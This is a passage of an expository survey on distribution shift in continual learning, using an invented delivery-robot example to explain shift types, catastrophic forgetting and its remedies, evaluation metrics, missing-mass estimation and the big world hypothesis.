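# Distribution shift at task boundaries in continual learning

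## Environments, tasks and the boundaries between them

In continual learning, a model learns from data that arrive in sequence and whose distribution changes over time. Researchers usually divide the sequence into tasks and train the model on one task at a time. The distribution changes when training moves from one task to the next, and again when the model is deployed in conditions that none of the tasks included. Both are cases of distribution shift, in which the data a model encounters later come from a different distribution than its training data. Neural networks cope badly with both. Training on a new task tends to erase what a network learned from earlier ones, and a network that does well on its training tasks may fail on slightly different ones.

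We use an invented example throughout. A delivery robot carries parcels along city pavements, and every few metres it must decide from a camera image whether the pavement ahead is clear or blocked. Its makers train it for a month in the harbour district, then a month around the university, then a month in a hillside suburb, before deploying it across the whole city.

### Contexts, tasks and two gaps

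A context c is one setting of the conditions that vary across the robot's work. Here each context is a district, though a fuller account would add the weather and the hour. The environment is the set C of all contexts the robot could meet in use, including those absent from its training. Each context has a distribution D(c) over pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct answer, here an image and the word "clear" or "blocked". The notation follows *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), which uses "context" where most of the literature uses "task". Keeping both words is useful because a task is partly a researcher's construction, a portion of experience that she treats as having one data distribution and one objective.

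Training consists of tasks T1 to TK, whose contexts form a subset S of C. In deployment, when the robot is put to its intended use, each context c occurs with probability q(c), so the data follow the mixture Σ q(c) D(c) over all of C. Coverage is the sum of q(c) over S, which is the share of deployment situations whose context appeared in training. If the training contexts are the harbour, the university and the suburb, and they account for 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the city's deliveries, coverage is 0.45.

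One gap is between tasks, such as between D(harbour) and D(university). It matters at the task boundary, where the data switches from one to the other, because the robot is changing its weights then. The gap to deployment is between everything in S and the mixture over C, and it remains after training has stopped. Stored images from the harbour can protect what the robot knows about the harbour, but they provide little information about an industrial estate it has never visited.

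The standard objective of continual learning covers only the gap between tasks. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that the learner at step k should fit the current task while keeping the total expected loss over tasks 1 to k low, with little or no access to the earlier data. This total includes only the tasks seen so far, and a robot could meet the objective perfectly and still fail on 55 per cent of its deliveries.

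Research on generalisation starts instead from the gap between training and deployment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from a number. The usual protocol trains an agent on 200 fixed levels and tests it on the full distribution of levels, with no further training. Those 200 levels come from the same generator as the test levels, whereas nobody picked the robot's three districts at random. The big world hypothesis also holds that the world far exceeds what any learner in it can represent. If so, no list of districts would be complete.

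In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) define a task as a stationary Markov decision process, which is a set of states and actions with fixed transition probabilities and rewards. They describe change either as the environment's rules depending on time, or as the rules staying fixed while a part of the state that the agent cannot observe changes. A fixed set C fits the second view well. When the robot leaves the harbour, the city stays the same and an unobserved variable, the context, takes a new value.

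### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians classify a shift by which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) changes. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while the relation between input and answer, P(y | x), stays the same. The robot's camera shows hedges and gravel in the suburb instead of the harbour's quays and cranes, but a fallen branch blocks the way in both places. In a label shift, the frequency of the answers P(y) changes while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. Parked bicycles block one stretch of pavement in twenty at the harbour and six in twenty around the university, but they look the same in both places. In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Robots may use the green painted lanes at the harbour, but the university reserves its green lanes for cyclists, so the correct answer for the same image there is "blocked".

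Label shift can change the best answer to an ambiguous input, because that answer depends on how common each answer is. Suppose a blurred image turns up three times as often on blocked stretches as on clear ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the pavement behind that image is blocked is about 14 per cent at the harbour and 56 per cent around the university, so the robot should go ahead at the harbour and stop around the university. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example, in which the same symptoms make the disease more probable during a pandemic.

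The definitions differ slightly. That medical survey requires P(x) to stay fixed in a concept shift when inputs determine answers. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), on estimating how common each class is, leaves P(x) unspecified in the same case and notes that definitions in the literature often don't state what happens to the distributions they leave out. Real boundaries rarely fit a single category. For example, the robot's move from harbour to university involves bicycles, green lanes and different buildings all at once.

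### What the learner knows about the task

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias distinguish three settings by whether the learner is given the context at test time and, if not, whether it must infer it. In task-incremental learning, the context is given. For example, a robot that works in several districts reads its district from a satellite receiver and learns a mapping from image and district to answer, X × C → Y. Using a separate network for each district would prevent forgetting entirely, so the challenge is to do better than that by using what is learned in one district to improve performance in others.

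In domain-incremental learning, the learner answers the same question in every context without being told the context (X → Y). The robot must judge "clear or blocked" anywhere, and it need not know where it is. In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes and the learner must choose among all of them (X → C × Y). Suppose the robot learns to name mooring ropes and forklifts at the harbour, bicycles and café tables at the university, and garden hoses and dustbins in the suburb. It must then tell a mooring rope from a garden hose, although no task included both. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to distrust tests in which the learner knows the task. If a task contains only one class, knowing the task reveals the answer.

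*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) distinguishes two ways training data can arrive. In task-based learning, tasks follow one another with clear boundaries, while in task-free learning the probability of meeting each task changes gradually and old tasks may return. Either can be combined with any of the three settings. Despite the similar names, "task-based" describes training, whereas "task-incremental" describes what information the learner has at test time.

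*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) instead defines a setting as "task-free" when the learner receives neither the identity of a task nor a signal at its boundary. Identity can guide the choice of behaviour, and a boundary signal can show when to consolidate what the learner has just acquired. "Task-free" has this meaning below, since a sharp boundary without a signal is as much a problem for the robot as a gradual one.

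### Forgetting, replay and regularisation

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss on the current task, and nothing in that loss penalises damage to earlier tasks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) explains that the weights that mattered for task A change to meet the objectives of task B. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small changes would mostly cancel out, but experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed drastic forgetting after only a little new training. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

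Replay imitates that interleaving. The learner stores some earlier examples, or trains a second model to generate similar ones, and adds the loss on them to the loss on the current data. Replay requires extra memory and computation, though a few old examples are often enough, because keeping a skill takes less training than acquiring it.

Weight regularisation stores no examples and instead penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks depended on while the network learns the new task. A common penalty is ½ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − vᵢ)², where wᵢ is the current value of a weight, vᵢ its value at the end of the previous task and Fᵢ an estimate of its importance. Elastic weight consolidation, which the 2016 paper introduced, takes Fᵢ from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight alters the network's predictions.

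In 2022 van de Ven and colleagues compared these remedies on Split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits cut into five tasks of two digits each. The replay method could keep 100 examples per class. Final accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no remedy | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
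| Replay of stored examples | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| All tasks together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

A score near 20 per cent in the last column is what a network would get by recognising only the two digits it saw last. Van de Ven and his co-authors suggest that regularisation preserves the network's ability to tell 0 from 1 while it learns to tell 2 from 3, but that nothing in training compares 1 with 2. Replay brings 1 and 2 together in training, but it does not fully solve the problem. On the harder Split CIFAR-100 images, it reached 37.6 per cent in the class-incremental setting, against 49.8 per cent for training on everything together.

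Later work is consistent with this account. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* under the same title and confirmed that elastic weight consolidation greatly reduces forgetting but slightly impairs the learning of new tasks. They used permuted and rotated digits, where every task has the same ten classes, so the result does not bear on the class-incremental failure. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) describes replay as the most popular strategy.

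### Scoring a sequence of tasks

The usual measures come from a matrix that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed. After each task the experimenter tests the model on all tasks and writes down R(i, j), the accuracy on task j after training on task i. For the robot the matrix might look like this:

| Tested after training in | Harbour | University | Suburb |
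|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| University | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Suburb | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.80. It doesn't show how accuracy differs between tasks. A model that scores 0 on its first task and 1 on its second has the same average as one that mastered the first and learned nothing afterwards.

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, measured from just after the robot learned each one to the end of training. Accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.70 on the harbour task and from 0.88 to 0.80 on the university task, so backward transfer is (−0.20 − 0.08) / 2 = −0.14. A positive value would mean that learning later tasks had improved accuracy on earlier ones.

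Chaudhry, Dokania and their co-authors define forgetting as the best accuracy the model had reached on a task before the latest round of training, minus its current accuracy. Accuracy on the harbour had risen to 0.94 while the robot trained at the university, so its loss is 0.24, and the average is (0.24 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.16. The two measures differ because backward transfer ignores the temporary gain. The matrix is still in use. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) applies it to streams of 100 tasks, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot learning, recommends reporting forgetting and backward transfer together with forward transfer, the benefit to later tasks.

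None of these numbers measures how much accuracy differs in deployment. Suppose the robot judges 60 per cent of images correctly in the districts it never trained in. Weighted by deliveries, its accuracy across the city is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.68, well below the 0.80 that a continual learning report would give. The matrix also omits changes in accuracy between its rows, such as the stability gap, a temporary drop on old tasks just after a new one begins.

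The rows depend on where the experimenter puts the boundaries. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that a stream of data has no predetermined tasks. Where one condition blends into another, the experimenter has to choose where to divide them. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) reports that splitting the same network-traffic data into 9-, 30- and 44-day tasks, with the same model and training budget, produced substantially different forecasting errors, forgetting and backward transfer. A forgetting score therefore depends on both the learner and how its data was split, so scores from different splits are not directly comparable.

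### Neighbouring problems

One-off domain adaptation also moves a model from one distribution to another, but only its performance on the new distribution matters. If the robot's makers tune it for the suburb and never send it back to the harbour, a drop in its performance at the harbour doesn't affect them. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* distinguishes continual learning from domain adaptation by the need to maintain performance on earlier tasks as well.

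Multi-task training also aims for good performance on many tasks, but in its simplest form the learner has all their data at once and can mix it freely. The "all tasks together" row of the digit results shows performance under this kind of training, which researchers treat as a target for continual learners. Some work in reinforcement learning uses "multi-task" for tasks that arrive one after another, so readers can't tell from the name alone which problem a paper addresses.

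Periodic retraining repeats the mixed approach. The makers keep all their data, add the new district's images and train a network from scratch. According to a 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues, companies tend to do this despite the computation required, because training on the new data alone causes forgetting and continuing to train on both old and new data often gives unsatisfactory results. A continual method has to match the performance of retraining with less computation, or work where the old data are no longer available.

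The robot does not change between retraining runs, and classical continual learning also places most learning before deployment. Hou, Zhang and their co-authors describe a field that is now moving towards systems that keep adapting in use. For a robot that learns on its rounds, each unfamiliar district becomes another task, and usually nobody tells it when it has crossed a boundary or gives it the correct answers.

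## Why training tasks leave part of the environment uncovered

Three arguments suggest that part of the city will stay uncovered even if the robot's makers keep adding districts to its training. Training is a limited sample of a large set of contexts, the robot may lack the capacity to retain everything it samples, and the city keeps changing after training ends. Each argument has its own premises, and none is enough on its own to show that the robot will fail in the places it missed.

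### Sampling

The premises of the sampling argument are that the environment contains many contexts, many of them individually rare, and that training makes a limited number of draws from them. Training will therefore miss many of the rare contexts, and the missed ones may add up to a large share of the robot's work. Statisticians call this share the missing mass, the total probability of everything absent from a sample. If training draws contexts independently, with the same probabilities q(c) as deployment, the missing mass equals 1 minus coverage, which is also the chance that the next context will be one the robot has never seen.

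A context with probability p is missing from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ over all contexts. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) begins from this formula. Common contexts add little to the sum because the sample almost certainly includes them, and extremely rare ones add little because their probability is so small. The largest contributions come from contexts with a probability of about 1 in n, which are missing from a sample of n draws about 37 per cent of the time.

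Suppose we describe the robot's contexts more finely, by street, weather, hour and crowd, and get a million of them. Suppose also that their probabilities are proportional to 1/rank, so that the second most common is half as likely as the first and the thousandth is a thousandth as likely. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the most common context accounts for about 7 per cent of deliveries. The table gives the expected missing mass, in per cent, for this environment and for two others in which all contexts are equally likely.

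| Draws | A million contexts, 1/rank | A million contexts, equal | 1,000 contexts, equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62.5 | 99.9 | 36.8 |
| 10,000 | 46.5 | 99.0 | 0.0045 |
| 100,000 | 30.6 | 90.5 | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.0 | 36.8 | practically 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.6 | 0.0045 | practically 0 |

With 1/rank probabilities, every tenfold increase in training up to a million draws reduces the uncovered share of the environment by only about 16 percentage points. With 1,000 equally likely contexts, 10,000 draws leave almost nothing uncovered. The difference comes partly from the number of contexts and partly from their unequal frequencies. A million equally likely contexts are at first harder to cover than a million unequal ones, because none of them is common enough to allow quick progress. By ten million draws, the robot has seen practically all the equally likely contexts, while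 rare contexts still leave 2.6 per cent of the unequal environment uncovered.

A small sample is unlikely to miss much less of the environment than expected. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies missing mass to the training data of language models, gives an upper bound of e^(−1.92ε²n) on the chance that, after n draws, the unseen share falls ε or more below its expected value. After 10,000 draws from the 1/rank environment, the robot is expected to have missed 46.5 per cent, and the chance that it has missed 43.5 per cent or less is below 1 in 30 million.

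The makers cannot compute the sum because they do not know the probabilities. They can instead use the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of contexts that appeared exactly once by the number of draws. This works because many contexts seen once are as rare as the unseen ones and were drawn by chance. In the 1/rank environment, about 625 of the first 1,000 draws would be contexts that appear only once, which gives the correct figure of 62.5 per cent.

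*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the Good-Turing estimate's worst-case expected squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, which means a typical error of at most 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 draws and about 20 points for 15. The estimate is less dependable when the missing mass is small and its order of magnitude matters. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) considers error relative to the true value and notes that Good-Turing can be inconsistent by this standard, so the ratio of the estimate to the true value may not approach 1 even as the sample grows. This matters to makers who must know whether the robot will meet something new once in 10,000 deliveries or once in 100,000.

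In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) adjust the Good-Turing estimate for small samples in which many contexts appear only once. They move the estimate towards one half, and move it further when such contexts make up more of the sample. In their worked example, a language model answers the same question 15 times, and the answers fall into six groups by meaning, three of which contain only one answer. Good-Turing gives 3/15 = 0.20 and the corrected estimate is 0.2037, against a true value that they set at 0.21. The gain is small, and in their synthetic tests the correction roughly matched Good-Turing on missing mass, though it did better on Google's word-frequency data.

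All of this assumes independent draws from the deployment probabilities, but the robot's makers chose three districts and collected thousands of images in each. No district appears exactly once, so Good-Turing estimates the missing mass as 0, when the true figure is 0.55. A team that picks its training sites for convenience cannot tell from the training data how much it has left out. A list of the addresses customers order from would be more useful.

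Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) makes the same assumption about whole tasks. It defines an environment as a set of tasks with a probability distribution Q over them, where each task is itself a distribution over pairs (x, y). The learner receives n tasks drawn from Q, with m examples of each, and chooses a set of hypotheses that should suit further tasks from Q. Baxter proved that if a set of hypotheses works well on enough training tasks, it will probably work well on new tasks from Q. The number of training tasks needed depends on how many sets the learner had to choose from. This guarantee can hold even if the learner has seen almost none of the environment's tasks. But it covers only average performance over Q, so the learner can still do badly on a rare task, and it no longer applies if the tasks in deployment come from a different distribution.

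### Capacity

If the set of contexts is fixed, a robot can make the missing mass arbitrarily small by training for long enough, but the capacity argument would still apply. That argument starts from the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the claim that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a notice from the Alberta research institute Amii for Javed's talk on the subject, adds that such an agent cannot represent the best policy even with infinite data. The agent must therefore use its limited memory for only part of the environment. If the part that matters most changes over time, the best agent will keep revising what it stores.

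Limited memory and low coverage are separate problems. Even if the makers trained the robot in every district, which would bring coverage to 1, it could still lack the memory to handle all of them well.

According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Javed and Sutton argue that the world will stay bigger than any agent, mainly because it becomes more complex as computing power increases. The robot's successor will have a larger memory, for example, but so will the other machines on the pavement. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a logical reason. An agent is part of its environment, so an exact model of the environment would have to include a model of the agent as big as the whole agent. An agent therefore cannot hold an exact model, though a robot can still deliver parcels with a rough one.

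*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) treats the question as one about growth rates. Let N be the number of possible states of the world and M the number of memory states the learner has, and suppose N grows in proportion to Mʰ. If h is below 1, memory grows faster than complexity and the best learner's loss falls to zero. If h is 1 or more, memory per state does not grow, and the loss does not fall to zero even though the learner has more memory. A hundredfold increase in the robot's memory would put it in a small world if the number of situations it had to distinguish grew tenfold, but leave it in a big one if that number grew a hundredfold. Nobody can determine h directly for a city, and defenders and critics of the hypothesis disagree about whether it is below 1.

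Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, define an agent's capacity, c, as the maximum amount of information its memory may share with everything it has observed so far. The agent's error is the long-run average gap between its predictions and the best predictions from the complete history. They propose two criteria for a simulated big world. First, the lowest achievable error should fall as 1/cᵏ, so that more capacity always reduces it. With k = 1, for example, a tenfold increase in capacity cuts the error tenfold. Second, the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning.

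On their account, a world with fixed rules can appear to keep changing to an agent with limited memory. Suppose that roadworks across the city stay put for years, but the robot can remember only the last 50 streets it visited. Whenever it returns to a street it has forgotten, it must learn about the roadworks there again, although nothing has moved. A robot with unlimited memory would eventually have no more to learn about them. However, limited memory does not always require endless learning. Kumar and colleagues point out that if every part of the history is equally informative about the future, an agent with a full memory loses nothing by ignoring new observations, because it would have to drop something just as useful to make room.

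*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines what it means for an agent to never stop learning. The definition starts with a basis, a set of fixed behaviours such as all the policies that one network could produce with different weights. A learning rule selects a member of the basis after each new observation. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it behaves like one member forever. A problem is an instance of continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

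In an example from Abel and colleagues, an environment has ten hidden sets of rules and a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching between them at each step. Over 250 runs, a learner with a constant step size earned a higher average reward than one whose step size shrank to zero. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising, since each set of rules has its own best policy and a learner that settles on one will be wrong after the next switch.

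Whether a problem meets the definition depends on the basis. Suppose the best robot forever uses one rule at the harbour and another at the university. If each member of the basis is a single rule, the robot never stops switching between members, so its problem is continual. If the basis also includes a policy that reads the satellite position and applies the appropriate rule, the same robot has been following one member since its first day. Abel and colleagues prove that, in all but special cases, some change of basis turns a continual problem into an ordinary one. They argue that a designer's choice of basis is not arbitrary, because memory and computation limit what anyone can build. This is reasonable, but it means that the main premise, that real environments exceed what a feasible basis can represent, must be shown separately from their definition.

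Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, try to derive this premise from the fact that an agent is part of its world. They assume an environment that works like an unbounded computer with local rules, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. The agent is a finite region of that environment. They prove that, under a condition on the region's boundary, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary agent that observes only part of its surroundings. They also prove that the region's size limits the agent's capacity, so it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour.

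To get from limited capacity to endless learning, they add an objective called interactivity. It is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. An agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. No agent can compute this exactly, so they substitute a version based on prediction errors and prove that an agent maximising it is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning.

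That second result is due in large part to the choice of objective. The substitute measures how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, so an agent whose predictor has stopped changing automatically scores zero. A robot rewarded for delivering parcels is not scored this way. Lewandowski and colleagues also claim that interactivity measures a general capability for adapting, but they call this a thesis and acknowledge its "speculative and philosophical nature".

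Their experiments have no outside world. The agent observes only its own actions, and must keep producing behaviour that it can learn to predict but could not have predicted without learning. A deep network with ReLU activations, a standard non-linear component, failed to keep this up. A deep network with only linear layers succeeded, and its score rose considerably with more layers and slightly with wider ones. The experiments therefore test whether a learning algorithm can keep adapting, but do not estimate how far a real environment exceeds a real agent.

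### Change after training

So far the set of contexts C and their probabilities have stayed fixed. The change argument is instead based on the premises that the environment keeps changing during deployment, in ways that training could not include, and that a system with frozen weights does not change with it. Suppose the robot starts with coverage of 1, and each year deliveries in contexts that did not exist during training replace 5 per cent of those in familiar contexts. After five years, its coverage is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

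In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) identify four sources of such change for reinforcement learning systems that still receive a reward signal while in use. They argue that these systems should keep learning.

Training tasks can leave part of the environment uncovered because the system's own actions change it. A recommendation system that repeatedly suggests certain content changes its users' tastes, and pedestrians who learn that a delivery robot always stops for them may no longer step aside. The environment also changes for reasons unrelated to the system, such as the seasons, ageing hardware or a shift in the market. Goals can change as well, because the people in charge revise their priorities or a regulator introduces a new constraint. For example, if the council closes green lanes to robots, this causes a concept shift. Finally, the system can encounter new sequences of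 actions and observations that no finite training phase included.

Novelty of this kind can arise without any change in the world. A flooded underpass may always have been one of the city's contexts, but so improbable that training missed it. Behdin and colleagues use the big world hypothesis to argue that such novelty is inevitable, so this part of their case depends on the arguments above. The other three sources do not depend on those arguments. For example, even a robot with unlimited memory, trained in every context that existed at the time, would need new information after the council changed its rules.

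Every situation is also new under their formalism, because it describes an environment by the full history of actions and observations, and an agent can never return to an earlier history. The robot's second visit to a street is a new situation even if the street has not changed, because its history now includes the first visit. Most such differences do not affect whether the pavement is blocked, so a proof that histories never repeat does not establish that the robot will need to behave differently.

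Behdin and colleagues tested the practical effect of change on a toy problem, the Rusting Pendulum. An agent applies force to a hinged rod to raise it and keep it upright, while friction at the joint increases over 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, they copied the learner's policy and ran the copy without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, copies made after the learner had converged did as well as the learner. On the rusting one, the copies' performance deteriorated because a policy learned at low friction did not include the larger forces needed later. The pattern held across 30 runs.

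The ordinary pendulum is a useful control because it shows that freezing a policy does no harm when the environment stays the same. But every frozen policy came from a learner that had trained only on the friction levels up to that point, so the comparison doesn't show how well a fixed policy trained in advance on the whole range of friction would do.

### From uncovered to failing

To predict failure, we must also assume that the system performs badly in the contexts it missed. If M is the missing mass, a is the robot's accuracy in familiar contexts and b is its accuracy in the rest, its overall accuracy is (1 − M)a + Mb. In the 1/rank environment after 10,000 draws, M is 0.465. If a is 0.95 and b is 0.50, overall accuracy is 0.74. If b is instead 0.93, overall accuracy is 0.94, and the makers would hardly notice that the robot had missed almost half the environment. The arguments from sampling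 and change are about M, but most of the objections to them are about b.

In some environments, b is as high as a. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers in 2007, and Behdin and colleagues accept that more learning would not improve their program's results. The rules of checkers are fixed and completely known, so a proof can settle positions that no sample of games would reach. No one could construct such a proof for a delivery robot, because it has no complete set of rules for its city.

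Very large models raise an objection to the capacity argument, because an over-parameterised network, which has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, may seem to have room for everything. Javed's talk included evidence that algorithms that work well in this regime can fail when the world is much bigger than the agent. Kumar and colleagues criticise the usual continual learning benchmarks because extra capacity soon brings diminishing returns there, so success on them is weak evidence about big worlds. They cite large language models, whose error keeps falling along a power law as training computation grows, as a precedent for their own criterion. The same trend can also support the objection, since the remaining error shrinks with each increase in scale. However, added capacity does not directly solve the problems of sampling or change, since a larger memory still lacks the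 layout of a street it has never been shown.

Broad pretraining might still supply the missing coverage indirectly. The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared representation of reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the big world hypothesis and points out that, if the platonic hypothesis is right, an agent with sufficiently broad training should transfer to the real world without further learning. The two hypotheses differ on whether the world's regularities are compact enough for one model to hold. If they are, an unfamiliar industrial estate is mostly a new arrangement of kerbs, lorries and gates that the robot already understands.

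Behdin and colleagues answer that pretraining gives a system a good start but remains limited by what happened during a finite training phase. Their answer is strongest for changes of goal, because a system cannot work out from general knowledge about pavements which lanes the council closed last week, and weaker for a new street that resembles old ones. They also allow that a model with fixed weights could count as a continual learner if it adjusts to information in its input, but they leave open whether a limited input is enough for continual learning.

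Experiments with generated video games give the best direct evidence on b. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin at the far end. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and even those trained on 16,000 did better on their training levels than on new ones. The next year Cobbe and others extended the work to the 16 games of Procgen. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

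These results suggest that low coverage does not reliably predict failure. The generator can produce a practically unlimited number of levels, so coverage was close to zero with both 100 and 10,000 training levels. Performance on new levels still improved greatly with the larger set, because more levels make it harder to succeed by memorising and easier to learn what the levels have in common. The results also show that this improvement requires a lot of variety. The robot's makers have three districts, far fewer than the number of levels in the smallest training set in either study.

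More recent work has used much more varied training tasks. In Kinetix (2025), Michael Matthews and colleagues trained an agent on tens of millions of generated two-dimensional physics puzzles, and it could solve some human-designed puzzles it had never encountered. In the CoinRun and Procgen tests, by contrast, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, as Baxter's guarantee requires. Later experiments moved the coin, which broke that condition.

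Good average performance can also hide a serious problem. If the missing mass is only 0.001, a fleet that makes a million deliveries a year will still meet about a thousand situations of a kind it never trained on. Behdin and colleagues single out rare events with very large negative rewards, which a system may treat as impossible because it has never seen one. The makers can ignore the thousand situations if they are mostly unfamiliar shop fronts, but not if a few are level crossings with failed barriers, even if overall accuracy is the same to three decimal places.

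### Where "never" is literally true

Whether training will ever cover the environment depends on the kind of environment and on how the training data reach the learner, though people sometimes conclude from these arguments that it never will.

The claim is false when the set of contexts is finite and fixed and the draws are independent and made from all of them. Every context is then drawn eventually, and Berend and Kontorovich show that with N contexts and n draws, where n exceeds N, the expected missing mass is at most N/(en), with e about 2.718. For a million contexts and ten million draws, the expected missing mass is at most 3.7 per cent, whatever the contexts' probabilities. The 2.6 per cent in the 1/rank environment is not far below that limit.

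If the environment has infinitely many contexts, each with positive probability, the claim is true in a weak sense. Any finite sample leaves infinitely many contexts unseen, but their total probability, called the missing mass, tends to zero as the sample grows. Berend and Kontorovich show that this can happen arbitrarily slowly. For any sequence of numbers that decreases to zero, some distribution keeps the expected missing mass above it at every sample size. In such an environment, the makers could double their training many times and see very little improvement.

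If contexts vary continuously, the claim is true but uninformative. The robot will never meet exactly the same temperature and angle of sunlight twice, so the missing mass stays at 1. To get a useful figure, the makers must decide which contexts are similar enough to count as the same, and a coarser grouping gives higher coverage. Coverage therefore depends partly on how they describe the environment, just as forgetting scores depend partly on where they divide the data into tasks.

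In practice, permanent gaps most often arise because some contexts have no chance of appearing in training. As long as the makers collect data only at the harbour, around the university and in the suburb, coverage by district stays at 0.45, whether they collect a thousand images or a billion. Adding a new training site can raise it.

Even if the makers train the robot on every context in use, its coverage can fall when deliveries move to new contexts. If they retrained it every year and 5 per cent of deliveries moved to new contexts between retrainings, coverage would fall from 1 to 0.95 over each year, then return to 1 with the next retraining. A robot that also learned while making deliveries could restore part of that coverage sooner, provided it received usable feedback about the new contexts.

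## How the shift is described and measured

Researchers describe a shift by what changes, how fast, whether it recurs and what causes it, and they measure its size with a distance between distributions. The description helps separate cases that coverage groups together, since coverage does not measure how far an unfamiliar context differs from the familiar ones or whether the difference matters. For example, a street with unfamiliar hedges and a street where the council has changed the rules both count as uncovered, but only the new rules change the correct answers.

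### What changes, how fast and why

In *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021) attribute every change in the data to a hidden context variable, much like the c used here. Their "real concept drift" is a concept shift in which the input distribution stays the same, and their "virtual drift" is a covariate shift. Virtual drift can bring new examples of familiar classes, as when a suburban hedge blocks the robot's way, or entirely new classes, as when the robot must start naming garden hoses. They add "criterion drift", in which the data stay the same but the learner's objective changes. For example, a reinforcement learning agent may forget what it knew when it switches from exploring to collecting rewards, but it doesn't need to detect the switch because it makes the switch itself.

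They equate the arrival of new classes with label shift, which keeps P(x | y) fixed, but also define it as leaving P(y | x) unchanged. Both conditions can hold only if each input has one certain answer. The blurred image described earlier meets the first condition but not the second, because its likelier answer differed between the harbour and the university.

The parts of a joint distribution are linked, so a change in one usually changes others. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a factory that makes products a and b in equal numbers, each with a defect rate of 10 per cent, and then halves the defect rate of a. The mix of products, P(x), stays the same, but the overall defect rate, P(y), falls to 7.5 per cent, and a's share of the defective items falls from a half to a third. Webb and colleagues count this as a pure change in P(y | x).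 *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) requires both P(x) and P(y) to stay fixed in concept drift, which would exclude this example.

Papers also define the same terms differently. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "concept shift" as a term both for a change in P(y | x) and for any sudden drift. Webb and colleagues use "concept" for the whole joint distribution, so for them every shift is concept drift.

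Shifts also differ in speed. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) describes gradual drift as a change in which the old and new processes coexist while the old one fades out, for example linearly or exponentially. The robot would experience this if its makers sent it to the university once a week, then twice, then every day. A slow change can also pass through intermediate states that match neither the old distribution nor the new one, as daylight does at dusk.

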